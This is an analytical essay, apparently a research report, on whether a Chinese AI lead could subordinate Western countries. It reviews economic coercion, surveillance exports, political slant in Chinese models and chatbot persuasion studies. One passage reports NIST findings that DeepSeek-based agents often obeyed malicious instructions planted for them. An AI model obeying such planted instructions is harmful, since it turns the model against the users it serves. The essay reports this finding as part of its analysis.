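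The American nuclear monopoly suggests that a new weapon takes years to become usable power, that a determined rival can refuse to give in, and that theft can end a monopoly earlier than its owner expects. The West would be in a better position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, when the Soviets had no nuclear weapons to answer a threat.

An AI monopoly is more frightening than the American nuclear monopoly was, for two reasons. Copying software is much faster than making plutonium, so an AI leader could expand its workforce of AI scientists and hackers as quickly as it could get chips. AI could also help invent the next weapon, which a bomb can't do, so the lead could keep growing while its owner decided how to use it. We also can't infer much from American restraint about what another government would do with the same advantage. I think the American case is fairly good evidence against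 quick domination, but weak evidence against domination after a long and growing lead.

### Nuclear weapons and coercive threats

A state with superior weapons might not need to use them if threats were enough. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They examined about 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour, for instance by giving up territory. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time and threats by other states about 32%.

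Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attack but bad for extracting concessions. A country that destroyed a city to win a border dispute would do enormous harm to its own interests and might ruin the territory it wanted, so the target doubts that the threat is serious. Conventional forces are more useful in such disputes because they can seize what their government wants.

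Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), found that when both sides had nuclear weapons, the side with the larger arsenal tended to win. The findings depend heavily on how researchers define a crisis and a success. Governments also choose when to make threats, and a weak country that gives way before anyone threatens it never enters the data. The raw success rates therefore cannot show what effect nuclear weapons have, but they are evidence against the idea that overwhelming destructive power reliably makes other countries obey.

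AI could weaken the mechanism that Sechser and Fuhrmann describe. A state that could switch off a rival's power grid for an afternoon, or sink its warships without killing a civilian, could carry out such threats one at a time and with little harm to itself. That makes them easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to what China could extract with a new weapon of mass destruction than with superior drones and hacking. A nuclear-armed target could still limit how far China pushed it.

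## Economic, technological and informational pressure short of conquest

China might subordinate Western states without threatening to attack them. It could impose a trade embargo, compromise technology they buy, such as phone networks, or slant the information their citizens rely on, such as chatbot answers. Nuclear weapons are little use against these kinds of pressure.

Finland lived under roughly this kind of subordination during the Cold War. It held free elections, but its governments avoided anything that Moscow might treat as hostile. In 1958 the Soviet Union, which disliked a new Finnish coalition, withdrew its ambassador and held up trade talks, and the coalition resigned within months. Finland was also under military pressure, because the Soviet army had fought it twice in the previous 20 years and stood on its border.

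### What faster growth could do

Aschenbrenner expects robots to come after automated research, which might let the leading country's economy grow by tens of percent a year. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that its output "would trounce those behind" within a decade at most.

Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%. After *n* years the first is (1.30/1.03)^*n* times as large as the second, which is 1.26 times after one year, 3.2 times after five and just over ten times after ten. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but if China grew by 30% a year and America by 3%, China would catch up in less than two years.

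If China's economy were ten times as large as a rival's, China could spend 3% of its output on its armed forces and the rival would have to spend 30% to match it. Breaking off trade between them would also do China much less harm, because trade worth 5% of the rival's economy would be worth only 0.5% of China's.

No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year for a decade. China's economy grew by about 14% in 2007, its best year this century. To double that rate, AI would have to speed up physical production as well as research. Robots would have to build factories, power stations, mines and more robots, and the slowest of these would hold back the rest.

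The assumption that the rival would stay at 3% is even more doubtful. If it gets the same technology after a delay and then grows just as fast, the ratio stops rising. A delay of seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models, would leave the leader about 15% larger. A two-year delay would leave it 59% larger, and a tenfold gap would need a ten-year delay. But countries also have to put the models to work. China already has more factories than any other country, and Western countries with equally good models might take years longer to build the robots and power stations they need. This is more likely to cause a long gap in growth than secrecy about the models.

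A country with a much larger economy also has to be able to use it to make others comply. The United States has an economy more than ten times as large as Canada's and has long bought about three-quarters of Canada's exports, yet Canada refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and kept trading with Cuba throughout the American embargo. This is weak evidence about a hostile neighbour, because the United States was a fellow democracy and an ally, but it shows that a tenfold gap is not enough by itself to secure compliance.

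### Chinese economic coercion in practice

China has already used trade to punish governments that displeased it, and those disputes are better evidence of what such pressure can achieve than growth projections are.

In April 2020 the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the following months China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, and blocked or slowed imports of coal, beef, lobster and timber. In November the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of 14 complaints, some of which directly concerned liberal institutions. The list included Australia's ban on Huawei equipment in 5G networks, hostile reporting in the Australian press, and Australia's laws against foreign interference.

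The cost was smaller than many Australians had feared. The treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said in September 2021 that sales of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion over a year, while sales elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. Winemakers did much worse because they lost almost all of their Chinese market. China kept buying Australian iron ore, which its steel mills needed. Australia kept the Huawei ban and the interference laws, and also in September 2021 it agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. A new government softened its tone in 2022 and later dropped two complaints at the World Trade Organization. China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024.

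In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese". Most countries insist on "Taipei", to avoid suggesting that Taiwan is a state, and Beijing wanted Lithuania to do the same. China downgraded diplomatic relations, blocked Lithuanian goods at customs and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Only about 1% of Lithuania's exports went directly to China, so the pressure on multinationals was the more serious threat. The Lithuanian president called the name a mistake in January 2022, but the government kept it for the rest of its term, which ended in late 2024. The European Union responded with a law, in force since December 2023, that lets it retaliate when a foreign government uses trade to coerce a member state.

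**Japan.** In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which implied that Japan might fight. Beijing demanded a retraction. It cut flights, warned its citizens against travelling to Japan, suspended seafood imports and, in January 2026, banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses (Liu, *China bans certain rare earths and other exports to Japan*, 2026). About 60% of Japan's imports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, come from China. An economist at Nomura Research Institute estimated that a three-month curb on them would cost Japan 0.11% of its annual output and a year-long ban 0.43% (The Straits Times, *Japan says China’s dual-use export ban ‘unacceptable’, rare earths in crosshairs*, 2026).

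Takaichi had not retracted the remark by then, and the pressure continued. By June China was choking off shipments of some critical minerals, hurting Japanese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). In October the Chinese foreign ministry was still defending the controls as a way to prevent Japan's "remilitarization". It was responding to a report that Tokyo had asked Washington to help get them eased, according to *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

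**The United States.** China's pressure was most successful against its strongest target. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, which caused problems for carmakers around the world. In October it announced a much broader rule, described in Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). Foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission even to sell each other goods made abroad, if Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of the goods.

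Trump threatened a 100% import duty in reply, but weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the October rule for a year, and the United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. Washington also reportedly agreed to delay a rule extending its export controls to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). Beijing therefore used its control of mineral supplies to delay an American national-security measure, a bigger concession than it got from Australia or Lithuania.

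The United States has not become obedient, however. After the truce, Trump still refused to let Nvidia sell China its newest chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). In November 2026 Washington announced a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods the day after China extended its suspension of a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony by only two months. China still prohibits sales of these minerals to the American military, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

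Beijing did best when it controlled something that buyers could not quickly replace and asked for a limited concession in return. It had more leverage over carmakers, who could not find another refinery, than over barley farmers, who could find other customers. It did worst when it wanted an elected government to back down in public. These disputes probably understate its influence because they leave out governments that keep quiet to avoid punishment. Delaying a regulation is also much easier than changing a country's alliances, and China did not come close to changing any country's alliances in these disputes.

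A lead in AI could give China another product that buyers cannot replace. For Beijing to use it as leverage, Western hospitals, banks and factories would have to depend on AI that only China could supply, and Beijing would have to be able to switch it off. It could not switch off an open-weight model that a company had already downloaded, but it could order a Chinese firm to shut down a data centre or withhold the next version. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese data centres abroad give Beijing "significant influence" over the markets that use them. If Chinese and Western AI were roughly equal, the threat would be weak, since customers could move to an American or European model only a few months behind. It would be serious if China had a lead of several years and refused to share. AI might also help other countries find substitutes for Chinese minerals, which would weaken Beijing's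 best current source of economic pressure.

### Exporting surveillance

China could also damage democracy abroad by selling governments the tools to watch and control their people. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, using data on deals for facial recognition systems. They started from a list of sources compiled by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched company websites and news reports and checked each deal by hand. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 of these deals and the United States in 215.

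Rich countries and near neighbours trade more of everything, so the economists adjusted for countries' size and the distance between them. They also compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. China was about as likely as other exporters to sell a given country those other technologies, but 47 percentage points more likely to sell it surveillance AI.

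They then classed a buying country as a mature democracy if it scored 7 or more on a standard index of political systems, which runs from -10 for the harshest autocracies to 10 for the fullest democracies. Relative to its other technology exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American sales showed no such difference.

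The timing of the deals suggests that some governments bought Chinese surveillance AI in response to unrest. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it imported Chinese surveillance AI in the same year rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. Its imports of American surveillance AI and of other advanced technologies did not rise. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese systems in years of unrest.

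Beraja and colleagues also compared the quality of elections before and after the period, using measures such as whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. In autocracies and weak democracies, elections deteriorated more where the government had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. One in 21 heavier buyers became a full democracy, compared with five in 23 lighter buyers. The economists found no deterioration in mature democracies.

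The economists do not claim that the cameras caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to crush the opposition may buy cameras and rig elections as parts of the same plan. The economists also found a similar but less certain decline where such governments had bought American surveillance AI, which suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality. Evidence from inside China bears more directly on whether the technology helps rulers prevent protest.

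The results are fairly reassuring for the West. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries did, averaging 18 deals each against 8.5, though most of it did not come from China. Their elections stayed fair, presumably because courts, opposition parties and the press limited how governments could use the technology. But the data end in 2021 and cover cameras rather than powerful AI. The comparison of elections also includes only 45 mature democracies, too few to rule out a small effect. A Western country whose institutions had already weakened for domestic reasons might behave more like the weak democracies in the sample.

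If Chinese exports help autocrats elsewhere stay in power, the West will have fewer democratic partners and more governments will be friendly to Beijing. That would be a setback for the West, but it would not give Beijing control over decisions in Paris or Ottawa.

### Dependence on Chinese systems and rules

Chinese technology inside Western infrastructure is a more direct danger than cameras in other countries. If Chinese firms ran a country's networks or supplied the AI that managed its power grid, Beijing could order them to spy or to cut off service. Western governments can avoid this by buying from other suppliers, and some have paid to do so. Britain, for example, told its phone companies in 2020 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Because a country remains exposed during the years that replacement can take, governments need to reduce their dependence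 before a crisis begins.

American officials worry that Chinese AI models might also contain hidden back doors that send out users' data. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted for them to find. Any competent hacker could exploit this weakness, so it gives Beijing no special power over users.

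China also wants to influence the international rules for AI. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) argue in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* that democracies should be wary of both, because China's own rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that might undermine the state. They and local experts compared how well six major AI powers protect free expression in AI, and ranked the United States first and China last.

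An international body can spread Chinese preferences among governments that already like them. It can also make Western products harder to sell if enough countries adopt technical standards that suit Chinese firms. But it could not make Germany censor chatbots unless the German authorities agreed. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama themselves spend much of their article on speech restrictions that American states, the EU and Brazil have devised without Chinese help.

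### Slant in Chinese models

Chinese models censor and distort political topics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and no American model refused more than 3%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

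The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weak technology or a shortage of data cannot fully explain it. Pan and Xu suspect government regulation, though their comparison cannot prove this. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models.

The distortion is often greater in Chinese than in Western languages. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Moonshot AI model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. Using English helped less on Taiwan, which matters more to Beijing than almost any other topic. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty, and two, including DeepSeek R1, scored zero in both languages.

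The slant may be harder to notice in newer models. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21,708 trials on nine small models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They looked for answers that advanced Beijing's official account, such as describing detention camps in Xinjiang as "vocational training centers". Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, even in the two Western models. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while slanted answers became more common. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing, but they may not notice that a fluent answer is misleading.

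The slant sometimes extends to foreign wars. An Estonian report found that DeepSeek added official Chinese positions to answers about the war in Ukraine without being asked, according to the think tank CEPA. In a second European test, DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian ones endorsed the Kremlin's claims. The slant does not seem to extend to American politics so far. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek R1 differed from a group of mostly Western models on sensitive Chinese topics but not on 100 questions about sensitive American ones.

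How much this matters depends on how many people in the West use Chinese models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reported that this newer model cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The American coding company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi, a Chinese model. But Anthropic, which has reason to stress the Chinese threat, concedes that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed models, and that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

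Western companies can also remove some of the slant. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found no unusual answers on Chinese topics in a copy of DeepSeek R1 that Amazon hosted. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the answers of a DeepSeek model that had denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. Albergotti reported that the new model acknowledged the camps. CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not explain why the censorship had not carried over. Yang and colleagues found plenty of slant in open-weight models, so it can remain when a Western company downloads one.

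### How far chatbots change opinions

Chatbots can change minds in the short run. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

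A country with better AI would gain little persuasive power from it. A model trained with ten times as much compute would move opinions by only an estimated 1.6 points more. Special training raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Persuasive AI is therefore already within reach of Russia, political parties and wealthy individuals, and China doesn't need to lead the world in AI to use it. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

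In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including former world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, mainly because it made more claims in the same time. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

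Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. A shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. If a tenth of a country's voters each had one such conversation and kept that much of the change, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, which could matter only in a very close vote.

AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The researchers warned that such conversations may be hard to arrange outside a paid survey. The typical conversation in the comparison with debaters lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most voters would give a stranger's political message.

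Knowing that a chatbot is Chinese may not make people harder to persuade. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese, though it was always the same OpenAI model. People initially had less trust in the good intentions of the "Chinese" chatbot, but it changed their minds just as much.

These experiments don't measure the effect of years of daily use, which matters most. Someone who asks a Chinese assistant about everything from recipes to foreign policy might gradually absorb its account of Taiwan without ever debating it, and repetition could offset the fading. For this to subordinate a Western country, though, Chinese assistants would have to become a main source of news there and be slanted in the voters' own language. Voters would then have to elect governments that deferred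 to Beijing, despite contrary arguments from rival parties, newspapers and chatbots. Researchers can test a popular model for slant at any time, and users can change assistants in minutes.

### How far each route could go

Of the three routes, only economic pressure could plausibly subordinate the West without much help from the others. It has already delayed an American security rule. To control Western policy on alliances or arms, Beijing would need much more leverage, either from a gap in growth that lasted for years or from AI services that nobody else could supply, and Western countries would have to face the pressure separately. Exports of surveillance technology would cause at most a setback for the West, although people in weak democracies could lose much more. Chinese technology inside Western infrastructure could contribute to subordination, but only if Western governments kept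 buying it. On present evidence, slanted models and persuasive chatbots would also cause at most a setback, because their effects are small or short-lived and other countries can use the same tools.

Economic, technological and informational pressure would be more dangerous together. A government facing a cut in essential supplies, hackers in its power grid and a public that had come to accept Beijing's view of Taiwan might well give way on the issue. It could still reverse the decision later if it kept its elections and found other suppliers. Finland, which often deferred to Moscow on foreign policy during the Cold War, joined the European Union in 1995, just over three years after the Soviet Union broke up.

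## What China's leadership would want from other countries

A Chinese lead in AI would endanger the West only if China's leaders wanted something from Western countries and were prepared to take it by force or pressure. France, for example, has enough nuclear warheads to destroy every large city in Britain, but the British government doesn't treat this as a threat because it sees no reason a French president would want to use them that way. Counting China's chips, missiles and refineries cannot show what its leaders want.

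Scobell and He (2026) argue in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* that American analysts often measure China's forces, economy and technology, and then assume that Beijing has ambitions to match. Chinese leaders make the same inference about the United States, concluding from its military power, alliances and cultural influence that Washington means to break up China and end Communist Party rule.

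### Authoritarian and aggressive states

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the American left-wing magazine Current Affairs, accuses Dario Amodei of equating authoritarian states, which deny their own people political freedom, with aggressive ones, which attack or coerce other countries. Amodei accepts in his January essay that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP. The Current Affairs essay replies that such repression, however bad, gives Americans no reason to fear an attack.

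The magazine argues that the United States has a much worse record of aggression than China. It cites the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland by force. It also faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look to another like plans for an attack, so both build more weapons and neither becomes safer.

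The distinction between repression at home and aggression abroad is sound. Myanmar's generals have killed thousands of their own citizens without trying to conquer Thailand, and Britain and France held colonies by force while they were democracies at home. Amodei's evidence about the CCP's intentions is mostly evidence of repression inside China, so the criticism is fair. But *Current Affairs* goes too far in calling China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor" than the United States. The United States has been militarily superior to almost every other country for decades. Modern China has never been in that position, so its better record abroad may partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

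A country's political system also affects how easily its aims can change. An American president who wants a war may face a hostile Congress, press and electorate. Xi Jinping faces much weaker checks, and so would a more aggressive successor. Authoritarian rule is therefore a reason to be less confident that Beijing's aims will stay the same, though it is poor evidence of what those aims are today.

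### What Chinese leaders say they want

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) make the most systematic case that China's aims are limited in *What Does China Want?*, an article in the journal *International Security*. They used computer-assisted text analysis on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. Their main sources were *People's Daily*, the party's leading newspaper; *Qiushi*, a magazine that explains party policy; and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They focused on three phrases that bear on whether China wants to dominate other countries.

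One phrase was "struggle", which sounds warlike in translation. According to a review of the article published by Sinica, a podcast about China, it overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty. Another was "the East is rising and the West is declining", which American officials often quote as a sign of ambition. *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a companion essay by Kang and colleagues, reports that this phrase has appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They read it as a description of how power is shifting, and note that Xi often follows it with the third phrase, that China has "no intention" of replacing the United States.

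They also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and in English, and found no statement that China wants to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone. In the 176 speeches where Xi mentioned the United States, the main theme was cooperation.

Kang and colleagues conclude from this that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". Beijing cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign trade, and above all about keeping the party in power. Most of its territorial demands are older than the party. In 1895, when Japan demanded Taiwan after winning a war, the Chinese negotiator Li Hongzhang wrote that the island was a province and "cannot be ceded to other countries". Kang and colleagues accept that China bullies its neighbours, but find no evidence that it wants to conquer countries it does not already claim.

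### The objections

In the summer of 2026, *International Security* printed four letters in reply under the title *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*. They were by Rush Doshi, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou, and Andrea Ghiselli with Todd Hall.

Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, objects in *The Challenges of Asking “What China Wants”* (2026) that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had admitted that nobody can know whether the stated goals are "empty rhetoric", but argued that they still show what the party wants its own people to believe, since it teaches those goals even in primary schools. Gruffydd-Jones replies that leaders may not believe what they teach.

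Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* also defends the article by arguing that a government that tells 1.4 billion people for decades that China is peaceful will suffer politically if it visibly does the opposite. The harm is probably real but small. In December 2022 the party dropped its zero-Covid policy within weeks, after nearly three years of telling the public that it was essential, and stayed firmly in power. A reader's comment below the Pekingnology piece makes the stronger counterargument that rising powers rarely announce that they want to dominate, and that Imperial Japan described its conquests as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. China's official statements might look much the same whether or not it planned to dominate other countries.

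Ghiselli and Hall object to counting words because Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms, so a search for "the United States" misses much of the hostility. In its May 2025 national security white paper, for example, which Scobell and He quote, Beijing accuses "some countries" of waging tariff, technology and public opinion wars against China, plainly meaning the United States. The finding that Xi's speeches mention America mainly in connection with cooperation is therefore weak evidence of goodwill. The close reading of 290 speeches holds up better against this objection, because a human reader can recognise a euphemism.

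According to the political scientist Minran Liu in *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations), Doshi wrote a letter accusing Kang and colleagues' article of cherry-picking and of treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Some official statements do fit the article's conclusions badly. Xi told the party congress in 2017 that China would be a global leader in national strength and international influence by the middle of the century. The Munich Security Conference (2025) quotes him as saying that China would "lead the reform of the global governance system". Kang and colleagues answer that wanting a larger role in global institutions is different from wanting to replace the United States, and that China's stated goal is a world with several centres of power. That is a reasonable reading, but their claim that Beijing rarely mentions global leadership still looks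 too strong.

Liu thinks the critics should meet the same standard. If military expansion, anger at American deployments and fear of containment all count as proof of Chinese ambition, it is hard to see what could count against it. He claims only that people who fear Chinese domination should be able to say what would change their minds, not that Kang and colleagues are right.

### A plan to replace the United States

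Doshi set out his own view in *The Long Game* (2021), before he helped direct China policy in the Biden White House. He too relied on Chinese texts, but he collected party congress reports, leaders' memoirs and internal speeches and ranked them by authority, according to Geopolx's profile *Rush Doshi*. His method gives most weight to the documents in which leaders tell officials what to do, whereas a count of newspaper articles gives a routine editorial about the same weight as an important one.

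Doshi found a strategy in three stages. After the Tiananmen Square protests, the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, all between 1989 and 1991, party leaders came to see the United States as their main threat. They set out to reduce its power over China without provoking it. After the financial crisis of 2008, they thought America was weaker and began building their own influence in Asia. After 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump, they extended the effort to the whole world.

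Doshi checks the texts against China's behaviour. In the first stage, for example, the Chinese navy bought mines, missiles and submarines, which are good for keeping American ships away, and put off building aircraft carriers. It built carriers later, when Beijing wanted to operate farther from its coast. The change fits Doshi's account well, though the growth of China's foreign trade would also have given it a reason to want a larger navy.

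The goal of this strategy, in Doshi's account, is an Asia without American alliances or troops and a China with great influence over much of the developing world. Beijing would also try to split Western alliances and promote autocratic norms over liberal ones. This would be a severe setback for the West, and American allies in Asia might become subordinate to China. But the book does not describe a plan to abolish elections in France or Canada.

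### A world safe for one-party rule

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, holds a position between these two. In a 2019 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, she argued that Beijing wants a world in which its form of government is safe. *What Does China Want?* (Kuo, 2025) summarises this view as saying that Chinese foreign policy serves the party's survival and is mainly defensive. On this view, Beijing doesn't need other countries to become dictatorships, but it wants them to stop treating dictatorship as illegitimate.

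Ideology is one reason to think that China's aims differ from the Soviet Union's. *The Ideology Trap* (Jo and Weiss, 2026) sorts ideologies by whether their content is universal or particular to one country, and by how widely a government promotes them. Soviet leaders held that communism would eventually replace capitalism everywhere. Xi's official doctrine is "socialism with Chinese characteristics", and he has told party officials that other countries cannot simply import China's model.

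Weiss also doubts that Beijing wants the work of running the world. At an April 2026 conference, she said that Chinese leaders and experts know how far global commitments have overstretched the United States and do not want to repeat the mistake (transcript in Kuo 2026, *The China Debate We're Not Having*). Dan Taylor, a former American intelligence analyst, agreed that Beijing wanted more influence but not the "tremendous additional burdens" of replacing the existing system.

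Weiss and Doshi both trace Chinese strategy to the party's fear for its survival, but they differ over how much the party needs in order to feel safe. Beijing's demands on the West are limited if the party would feel safe once foreign support for Taiwanese independence and Western pressure over human rights ended. But if the party believes it can never be safe while the United States is the strongest country, it has a defensive reason to displace the United States.

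Some evidence supports the more worrying possibility. A government that feels threatened can do as much harm as an ambitious one, and Scobell and He think Beijing sees America as an existential threat, although they reject the idea that China plans to dominate the world. They cite a 2024 Tsinghua University survey in which 87.5% of Chinese respondents believed that the United States wanted to contain China's development, and almost half thought it was trying to subvert China's political system.

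### Whether aims grow with power

All of these readings draw on evidence from a time when China could not have dominated the West. Governments tend to want more when they can get more. George Washington advised Americans in 1796 to avoid permanent alliances, and for about 150 years they mostly did. By the late 1950s the United States had promised to defend more than 40 countries, which an analyst would not have predicted from the presidential speeches of the nineteenth century.

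Kang and colleagues reply that China's main territorial demands stayed the same while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. Some of its aims shrank as it became richer. Under Mao, when China was poor, it sent weapons and money to communist rebels across South-East Asia. Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy to foreign trade, wound down most of that support. In *What China Will Want*, Legro (2007) warned against inferring a country's future intentions from its growing power alone. He argued that a rising power tends to change its foreign policy when events discredit the existing one and a convincing alternative is available.

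**Land borders.** China's record on land borders is the best evidence of its restraint. The political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949 and found that it had offered substantial compromises in 17, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. For instance, it gave up more than 500 square kilometres to North Korea in the 1960s and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. It also does not claim the nearly four million square kilometres outside its current borders that the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, once held. According to MITRE's *China's Strategic Vision*, Mao complained that Russia had unfairly taken 1.5 million square kilometres, but China never acted on this.

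But Fravel also found that China usually compromised when its leaders faced serious trouble at home, such as the Tibetan revolt of 1959, and needed their neighbours' cooperation. Leaders who used AI to suppress unrest would need that cooperation less. China's territorial claims can also grow. In 2020 Beijing publicly claimed a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan that had never been part of the two countries' border talks.

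**The South China Sea.** Most of China's claim is older than the People's Republic, since the Nationalist government published a map with 11 dashes around the sea in 1948. The Communists later removed two of the dashes, apparently as a gesture to North Vietnam. China has changed how it enforces the claim. It began building large artificial islands in 2013, and in 2015 Xi said that China did not intend to militarise them. It then installed missiles there. In March 2024 a Chinese coastguard ship injured Filipino sailors with a water cannon.

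Ghiselli and Hall cite such clashes as evidence that China takes more risks as it grows stronger. The record is mixed, because the deadliest clashes came when China was much weaker. It seized islands from South Vietnam in 1974. In 1979 it invaded Vietnam, mainly to punish it for overthrowing Cambodia's government, and withdrew within a month. In 1988 its navy killed 64 Vietnamese at a disputed reef. China has not fought a war since 1979. It now applies pressure more often and over a wider area, but kills fewer people.

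**Taiwan.** Beijing has wanted the island since 1949, but its means of taking it have grown. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* attributes much of China's military build-up to preparations for an invasion or blockade. Because the claim is so old, an attack would be weaker evidence than it might seem that Beijing wanted anything else. Kang and colleagues argue in *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, published by Pearls and Irritations, that Taiwan is a special case and "not the first in a list of targets". But conquest would be no less aggressive because the claim is old. Taiwan is a democracy of 23 million people, most of whom don't want Beijing to rule them.

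**Critics abroad.** The clearest growth has been in the party's reach into other societies, including Western ones. Freedom House, an American research group, counted 214 physical attacks that China directed at exiles and other targets abroad between 2014 and early 2021, more than for any other government. One target was Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who sold books about Chinese leaders. He disappeared from his home in Thailand in 2015 and reappeared in Chinese custody. In July 2023 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million for information leading to the arrest of each of eight activists living in Western countries.

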